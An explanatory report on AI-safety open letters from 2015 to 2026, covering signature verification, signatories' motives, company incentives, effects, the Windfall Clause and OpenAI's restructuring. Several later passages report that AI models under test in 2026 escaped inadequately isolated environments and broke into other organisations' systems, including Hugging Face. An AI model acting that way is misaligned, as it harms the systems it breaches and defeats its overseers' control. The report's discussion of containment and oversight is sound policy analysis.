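Organisers first write the text, deciding what to ask for, whom to ask and which reasons to give. The pause letter called for a halt that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, AI labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit how labs applied them. The letter stated that this did not mean stopping AI development in general. Fortune (2023) noted on 29 March that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the halt.

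The letter's organisers also made mistakes. An early version said that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later said that it was not and would not be for some time, and the published text does not mention GPT-5. To support their claim that AI posed profound risks, the writers cited 12 books and papers, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had expressed concern about how the letter used their work. Although nobody needs permission to cite a published paper, readers of a public letter can easily take a citation as support, so the organisers would have been wise to ask first.

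The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, avoided most of these problems by writing a single sentence. David Krueger, then a researcher at Cambridge, had suggested the format because more people could agree on one sentence than on a long letter. In the Statement on AI Risk, released on 30 May 2023, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. A 22-word statement leaves little room for factual mistakes, but it also leaves none to explain how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it.

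Organizers next recruit the first signatories. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry, and had their signatures weeks before publication. These signatories attract others. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Struckman and Kupiec that the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact".

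In September 2026 a group of mathematicians who were fellows of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about the pace of AI development. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* opens with their "extreme concern" and an assurance that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that this mattered because people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype from the companies, and mathematicians could see the speed of progress independently. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, supported the letter and published Green's announcement on his blog. He could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry, and the group wanted to protect its claim to independence.

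Organisers then have to check that the signatures are real. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), every signatory of the 2015 letter on beneficial AI confirms an email address, filters catch spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews the name. The institute labels a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration that they signed.

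In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's checks failed to keep fake signatures off its open letter. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list before the letter was officially published. Altman's signature would have meant he was calling on his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. After publication, Altman's name appeared again and the rapper Ja Rule's reached the top of the list. Asia Economy's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, also names the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter, among the fake signatures. In the online discussion *FLI open letter*,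 readers noticed that Xi's entry described him as head of the "Poeple's Republic of China".

The institute stopped displaying new signatures while its staff caught up, and said it had verified the names near the top. By then the false names had made people doubt the genuine ones. People working in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the list. A Reuters reporter had to confirm that Elon Musk had signed, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, vouched for the signature of Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field.

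Two months later, the Center for AI Safety checked signatories more strictly. They had to confirm a work email address, and staff decided whose names were notable enough to publish. The process was slow, and some signatories overlooked the confirmation email. Supporters complained that people they had persuaded to sign could not find their names on the list. Organisers who collect thousands of names quickly will let in some false ones, but checking each name may take longer than the press stays interested.

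Organizers usually release a letter to the press under an embargo, so journalists see the text early and agree not to publish before a set time. The pause letter leaked at this stage, which made the trouble with signatures worse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people maliciously added names before the institute was ready.

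Organisers also lose control of a letter's wording once it reaches the headlines, and sometimes they change the wording themselves. The Statement on AI Risk made a claim about priorities, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", made one about the size of the risk. A person could want governments to give AI the same priority as nuclear war because hardly anyone was working on it, without thinking the two dangers equally large. Roose (2023) likewise wrote in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the signatories put AI "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

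Reporters also disagreed about what the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence wanted. In the statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Fortune (2025) described this as a ban. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* uses "pause" in its headline and "slowdown" in its text.

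Organisers often keep adding signatures to an open letter after its release. On 13 October 2026, scientists published a letter asking developers to disconnect "cyber-capable" AI models, which can find and exploit flaws in software, from the internet by default. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* gives more than 200 signatories on that day, and CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* gives around 400. The news agency dpa-AFX counted 463, from 34 countries. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) gives 499 by 19 October. The counts probably differ because reporters saw the list at different times, so a count is of little use without its date.

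A letter's signature count can also fall. The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March 2023 and more than 1,800 two days later. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page showed 33,705 in February 2026 and 31,810 that August. The institute may have removed false or duplicate names or changed how it counts.

Even an accurate count of signatures mixes professors with members of the public, and it leaves out the people who saw the letter and declined to sign. Four hundred signatures could represent most of the specialists in a subject or a small minority of them.

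### The main letters, 2015 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute followed its January 2015 letter on beneficial AI with a more specific one that July. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which choose and attack targets by themselves. They argued that if one major military power developed these weapons, others would follow. They also expected the weapons to reach terrorists and dictators, because factories could make them cheaply without rare materials. The signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build chemical or biological weapons and have supported treaties against them. In Puerto Rico six months earlier, Selman had predicted that researchers might agree on a ban of this kind.

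| Date | Letter and organiser | What the signatories asked for | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on beneficial AI, Future of Life Institute | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Over 70 on 11 January 2015; 11,251 by September 2026 | Grants of about $7 million to 37 research teams |
| July 2015 | Letter on autonomous weapons, Future of Life Institute | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | More than 1,000 researchers at release | Governments continued talks that had begun in 2014, with no ban by the end of 2025 |
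| March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 1,100 on 29 March 2023; 31,810 by August 2026 | The leading companies did not pause |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction; no specific act | More than 350 on 30 May 2023 | The British prime minister said his government was looking at it carefully |
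| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 850 public figures at first; 134,015 by August 2026 | No prohibition a year later |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, staff of AI companies | Means of slowing automated AI development | 1,134 on 28 July 2026 | Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety in September |
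| September 2026 | Letter to the Royal Society's president, mathematician fellows | A declaration that the pace of AI is an emergency | 42 on 16 September 2026; almost 200 a day later | Other researchers added their names |
| October 2026 | Letter on isolating cyber-capable models, AI and security researchers | Disconnection from the internet by default, an international body and public reports of failures | Around 400 on 13 October 2026; 499 by 19 October | Too recent to judge |

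### Why people signed the pause letter

As students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They contacted the first hundred signatories with public email addresses. They also contacted nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because these people were likely to see a message from their own university. They asked each person for a 30-minute interview and offered two short online forms to those who didn't have time.

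Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 of them conversations. The contributors lived on five continents and included professors of computer science and law, retired academics and company heads. The pair wrote the study for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed, though every interviewee read and approved how it represented them.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, the head of a research company, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one, and he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, even though he had signed a call for it to do so. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

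They all believed that companies were moving too fast and that someone should say so publicly. Some wanted to help the developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when each was afraid of falling behind the others. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he believed that regulation, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with more public attention even if the moratorium failed. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

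Their worries were just as varied. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Most mentioned lost jobs. Others talked about propaganda, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, and a few companies becoming more powerful than many countries. Winfield was angry about how companies treated the low-paid workers who moderate content for them. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few mainly concerned with extinction. He thought even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build the technology.

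Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was very small and biased. People with doubts about what they had signed may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The students mostly wrote "several" or "many" instead of giving numbers, so readers can't tell how common each view was. The early signatories were largely people the institute had approached, so they may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later.

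Even so, the interviews are good evidence that not everyone who signed wanted a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute had never claimed that they all did, and acknowledged in its FAQs that not all the signatories agreed with the letter completely. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told the students that people sign such a document if it is close enough to what they believe, even if they don't agree with everything in it. Signing on that basis is reasonable, but it leaves the public with a misleading picture of what experts want, because a newspaper reader sees one demand with a thousand names under it.

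### Demand and breadth

The pause letter attracted almost no leaders of AI companies. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names Musk as the only exception, but Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed. Two months later, the heads of three of the leading AI companies, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Statement on AI Risk, agreeing that their own technology might cause human extinction.

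The second statement was far more alarming than the pause letter, but it required nothing of its signatories. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the new statement, at 22 words, hardly had more. His two positions are consistent, since a demand to stop work needs more technical detail than a general statement of concern. They also show how much easier it is for a chief executive to acknowledge a danger than to agree to a particular remedy.

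The organisers of the Statement had a good reason for leaving out a remedy. In an accompanying text, they wrote that people still found it hard to speak openly about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make this easier. A researcher who privately fears extinction may stay silent to avoid looking foolish. Seeing hundreds of respected names under a single sentence makes it easier to speak up, even if that sentence proposes no policy.

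The pause letter raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace us and loss of control over civilisation, so people with very different worries could each find one they shared. This helps to explain why Vardi and Koppel both signed it. The Statement left the choice of remedies open, but signing it meant taking the risk of extinction seriously.

Two letters from 2025 suggest that a stronger demand does not always mean less support. In September, more than 200 scientists and politicians issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as launch nuclear weapons. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, notes that Musk, Altman and Amodei did not sign, and thinks the crucial difference from the earlier letters was the demand for binding rules.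 But Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, did sign, as did people who worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Employees can sign as individuals, but when a chief executive signs, people will expect the company to act accordingly.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month later. It made a stronger demand than the pause letter and had about four times as many signatures by August 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls the statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Center is a friendly judge with similar aims, but the list does include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign. A prohibition on superintelligence would rule out a central goal of the companies trying to build it, but would take nothing away from most people,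 who have never used such a system and may not want one.

The wording helped too. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe. The statement sets no date or test for either condition, so people who expect scientists to agree within five years can sign it alongside people who think they never will.

In the summer of 2026, company leaders signed letters with practical proposals. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Amodei among the 1,134 signatories of Pacing the Frontier, all of whom worked at companies building frontier AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted companies to have the option to slow down later, with help from a third party.

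A month later, more than 100 companies signed a letter on defending computer systems against AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). They wanted AI labs to provide their best models to hospitals and infrastructure operators, and governments to help coordinate and fund the defence (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026). The demand was specific, and the leading companies supported it. Meeting it would also put their products into more hospitals and power stations, partly at public expense.

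So whether company leaders signed depended less on how specific or severe a demand was than on how it affected their own plans. They signed when the demand helped those plans or left them alone, and mostly did not when it interfered with them. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons also fits this explanation. Its signatories wanted an outright ban, and Hassabis signed, but his company did not make weapons. Musk fits less easily, since he signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

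The two letters from the autumn of 2026 came from people who had largely stopped seeking support from companies. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that the mathematicians' list grew from 42 to almost 200 within a day, still far fewer than 134,015. But they were asking the Royal Society to take a position, and 42 of its own fellows and foreign members may influence it more than a large petition would.

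The signatories of the October letter made three demands that could burden AI companies. Developers should use highly secure containment, starting by "air gapping" their cyber-capable models, which means cutting them off from outside networks. An international body should set standards for safely giving models more access. Developers should also have to report security failures to that body, which would eventually make them public. The best-known signatories were academics, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) also names signatories close to government, including Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who co-lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, who had just joined the Canadian prime minister's AI advisory council.

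LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk, CNA reported. According to InfoCom, the signatories also treated the incidents partly as failures of basic security and asked for an engineering remedy. He and the signatories therefore partly agreed on the cause.

This explanation is based on about ten letters by different organisers, and outsiders don't know which company leaders the organisers asked to sign. Still, it should affect how people read a list of signatures. If the head of an AI company has signed a warning, it is worth checking what the company would have to change. If company heads haven't signed, that may be more because of what the letter would require of their companies than because they disagree about the risk.

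### What followed and what the letters caused

The leading AI companies did not pause in 2023. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) quoted Aguirre's complaint that companies acknowledged massive risks but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" they might slow down. When the institute launched its superintelligence campaign two years later, CyberScoop editor Otto wrote that the companies had not heeded the request to pause.

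A letter's effects are hard to trace, even when the result seems as simple as this one. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If OpenAI had then gone six months without training a more powerful model, an outside observer might have thought the letter had worked, when the company had only kept to its existing plans. Reiner believed companies had slowed down a little, but he told Struckman and Kupiec that it was impossible to know whether they would have rushed even faster without the letter. Perilli doubted anyone with a chance to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in the way.

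The pause letter probably did more to attract attention. Perilli thought it was the only way to get so much media coverage, and the students credited it with making the risks of AI almost as mainstream as AI itself. But the students were talking to people who had signed, and the letter came out a week after GPT-4 and four months after ChatGPT, when millions of people had just tried the technology. Reporters and politicians would have discussed its dangers without any letter, though perhaps later and with less talk of a pause.

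The Statement on AI Risk reached the British and American governments. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and the White House press secretary answered a question about it. These responses don't show that the Statement changed what either government did.

The October 2026 letter shows how easily people can mistake earlier events for a letter's results. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report, lists politicians' reactions. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the European Commission, considered the EU's AI Act sufficient, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international board to evaluate AI models. But according to CNA, Virkkunen made her comment on the Friday before the letter came out,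 and Karadeglija dates Solomon's talks with other ministers to September. The Trump administration also lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models two days before the letter, and the signatories might well have received the credit if it had done so two days after.

All of these people were reacting to the same events that summer, when AI models being tested escaped from inadequately isolated environments and broke into the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said worries about such escapes directly prompted the letter. If a government introduces new rules on isolating AI models, the scientists may have influenced it, but the escapes alone could have been enough to make it act.

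Governments had likewise begun discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, a year before researchers asked for a ban, so their letter did not start those talks. The January 2015 letter on beneficial AI is more likely to have had an effect. Musk announced his gift days later, and the money paid for the kind of research the signatories had recommended. But he had also attended the Puerto Rico meeting and may have decided on the gift there.

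The demands in the latest letters will be easier to check. Anyone can see whether the Royal Society has declared an emergency, and an AI company can show an auditor whether it has disconnected a model from the internet. Showing that a letter caused the change would still require evidence from inside the organisation, such as minutes or accounts from the people who made the decision.

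## Shared benefit, from principle to commitment

The signatories of the January 2015 letter wanted AI to benefit society, a goal few people would dispute, but they did not say who in society should benefit or who should decide what counts as a benefit. Since then, researchers and companies have written more specific statements, and some companies have taken on duties that a court could enforce. Many of these statements and duties concern shared benefit, the norm that the gains from AI should reach people at large and not only its owners.

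### What "benefit" can mean

Someone who thinks AI should benefit society may want the largest total gain in wealth, health or knowledge, whoever receives it. Or they may care most about distributing the gain fairly, avoiding harm, or giving the public a say in what counts as a benefit. A society can easily achieve one of these without the others. If an AI system doubled a country's output and its owners kept the whole increase, the total gain would be huge, but nobody else would be better off. If the owners then paid every citizen an equal dividend, the distribution would be fair. But the public would still have had no say, and might have preferred shorter working hours or slower change.

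Three early texts reflect different choices among these aims: the 2017 Asilomar principles; the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, which several large technology companies adopted; and OpenAI's 2018 Charter.

| Text | Total gain | Distribution | Harm | Public say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | Implied by the goal of "beneficial intelligence" | Prosperity "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity" | Safe systems, and planning for catastrophic risks | Respect for existing "social and civic processes" |
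| Partnership on AI tenets | "Maximize the benefits" | "Benefit and empower as many people as possible" | Privacy, security, human rights | "Educate and listen to the public" |
| OpenAI Charter | Not a stated aim | Use of the most advanced AI "for the benefit of all" | Safety research, and no uses that "harm humanity" | None |

Under the first of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles, researchers should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". This leaves open who benefits, and principle 14, on shared benefit, deals only with how many people do. A company could satisfy principle 14 by giving a billion people a free chatbot, even if it kept all the profit. Principle 15, on shared prosperity, covers money but doesn't specify who has to share it, so companies and governments can each leave that to the other. Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence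 only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". None of the 23 principles includes a way to find out which ideals people share.

The Future of Life Institute did not regard the list as finished. In the institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh calls the principles "just a start", and the institute asks readers how to keep the benefits from staying with a handful of developers. It later included "shared benefit and prosperity" in its proposals for the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology. California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles as guiding values, according to AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a machine-written summary in a database of AI laws. But such a resolution only expresses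 an opinion, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it or the principles.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that each company would have a representative on the group's ten-member board, and that the group would recommend good practice and did not intend to lobby governments. The Partnership's first tenet is almost identical to Asilomar's principle 14. The organisers at Asilomar had compiled their first draft from existing reports, so they may have taken the wording from the companies.

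The Partnership's members went further than the Asilomar participants in giving the public a say. They agreed to seek feedback from people outside the field, and thought AI research should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders". Still, seeking feedback gives the public much less power than a vote would, and the tenets do not mention profits. Members only "endeavor to uphold" the tenets, which include no penalty for failing. A complaint that a founding company had broken them would naturally have gone to a board on which that company sat.

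OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Fortune (2026) compared its filings over the years and found that in 2016 and 2017 it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". This is closer to a promise of equal shares than anything in OpenAI's Charter. The Charter's commitments on "broadly distributed benefits" concern the use of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", but it did not promise anyone a share of the money.

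OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. OpenAI promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. These are unusually strong commitments for a technology company, but the Charter included no way for humanity to hold OpenAI to them.

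OpenAI published new principles in 2026 and left the Charter on its website. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the company now thinks decisions about AI should be made democratically, not by a few laboratories, and recommends that governments consider new economic structures. The new principles give the public a say, which the Charter did not, but OpenAI mostly offers this as advice to others, whereas in 2018 it wrote "we commit".

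### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could have produced them. The money would benefit humanity broadly and help people whom AI had harmed, for example by paying to retrain workers who had lost their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues did not think mass unemployment was inevitable or even probable, but they wanted to prepare for it. They also hoped to limit inequality and make political upheaval less likely.

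The company would owe nothing on ordinary profits. It would pay a higher percentage on each successive slice of profit above a threshold, as people do with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues tied the slices to world output, so the threshold would rise as the world economy grew. World output is now very roughly $120 trillion a year. The table applies their illustrative schedule to a company with a profit of $2 trillion in one year.

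| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on this slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe $170.8 billion, about 8.5 per cent of its profit. Even at the top rate it would keep half of every extra dollar, because O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to always have a reason to earn more. They set the low rate on the second slice so that a company would start with small payments. These would show that the company meant to comply, and would also test whether the arrangement worked.

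A company can become very valuable, and its owners very rich, long before it reaches these thresholds. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in late 2026, although it had made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Under the Windfall Clause's schedule, OpenAI would owe nothing until it made more than $120 billion a year in profit.

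O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign because the promise is cheap while such profits are unlikely. They imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060, when the world economy might be worth $268 trillion. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the long wait and the small chance of success, they put the expected cost at $649 million in today's terms, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

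The low expected cost also matters legally. American courts give managers a lot of freedom to donate company money, and judge a decision by what the managers could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the Clause to the share options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later gained more than $5.3 billion from them, but that did not make the original decision improper.

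The same reasoning exposes a weakness, because a pledge that costs a company little to make could later require it to give away hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The company would then have a strong reason to look for a way out and plenty of money to spend on lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about contractual loopholes and creative accounting. They thought careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some evasion, but admitted that the Clause alone probably could not deal with a company that deliberately broke its word. They left the design of enforcement for later. A charity that was a party to the contract could presumably sue for the money, but it is doubtful that anyone could if the company had merely announced the pledge.

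Many people would rather tax such profits and let elected governments spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that this might be better overall, but replied that a willing company can adopt the Clause without the political majority that a large tax reform needs. A company could also send the money abroad, whereas most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. They would also release companies from the pledge if it and their taxes together became too heavy a burden. *Democratising AI* (2023), which treats profit-sharing as one of several meanings of "democratising" AI, raises the concern that taxes may not be enough if a few AI laboratories monopolise the windfall.

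Who receives the money is the least settled question. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the people distributing it to be effective, accountable and legitimate in the public's eyes, but also acceptable to AI developers so that companies would sign. These aims can conflict, since a company might prefer to fund medical research under its own name while the workers it had replaced would prefer cash. *Democratising AI* adds another group with a claim, the people whose labour and creativity went into developers' training data.

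### OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

OpenAI had already limited its investors' profits. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise money for research. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the earliest, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. This resembled the Windfall Clause, except that the recipient already existed and would get everything above the limit. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* notes that by law the business had to put the nonprofit's mission before commercial interests.

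By 2025 OpenAI wanted a structure that would attract far more money. It said that making its services broadly available to everyone required "hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually require trillions". It first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, critics urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose, and argued that the change would weaken the attorneys general's power to do so. Both officials also pressed the company, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

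OpenAI still removed the cap when it completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all owners now hold ordinary shares. The foundation received 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

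Whether the public gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have had to wait until investors had received their maximum, and would then have received everything above that. With ordinary shares, it gains from any growth in the company's value, but other owners will probably keep most of an extreme windfall, which the cap was meant to prevent. Among the critics, Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed the foundation's ability to start spending sooner, but regretted the loss of a limit on investors' influence if OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that the nonprofit would no longer own AGI itself by default, as it would have under the old arrangements.

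So far the foundation has given away very little of what it owns. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its holdings as of the end of 2025 and puts its grants that year at about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on its new rank. Comparing the grants with the holdings is a little unfair, because the foundation had held its new shares for only two months and cannot pay grants in shares as easily as in cash.

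In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, on areas such as curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs. Not For Private Gain points out that this is less than 1 per cent of its wealth, whereas a private foundation would have to spend 5 per cent by law. In July 2025 OpenAI's own advisers, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), had urged the nonprofit to "go big, and go bold", and to use its resources to close economic gaps and share AI's benefits broadly. OpenAI did not have to follow this advice.

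### Who can enforce a duty to humanity

The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its public purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI registered its business, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting this balance, so the people who are supposed to benefit cannot. Shareholders who sue must normally own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them.

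The nonprofit's duties are different. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and for OpenAI these are "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had spent more than a year on her review and hired a financial adviser. She and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

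- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.
- The company gives the foundation the staff and technology that it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge.
- The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
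- The foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. That makes these commitments much firmer than the Charter was in 2018. But the strictest rule covers safety and security, and no term sets how much money the foundation must give away. The company also has to publish the Charter, but it is unclear whether a court would enforce the Charter's pledge that OpenAI will stop competing with a rival that is about to build AGI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that even safety would be hard to enforce because neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it explicitly.

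In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has appeared since. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others.

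Two months after this testimony, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and found no public sign that the foundation had its own staff to oversee the company. It also reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had described the foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". If that is accurate, the foundation is leaving much of the work of protecting the public to the company it is supposed to oversee.

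OpenAI had also agreed to put a second director on the foundation's board who would not sit on the company's. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general can enforce the number of independent directors but will find it harder to check how independently directors vote.

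Elon Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose by suing its leaders in 2024, alleging that they "stole a charity". Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself, and that he now owned a competitor.

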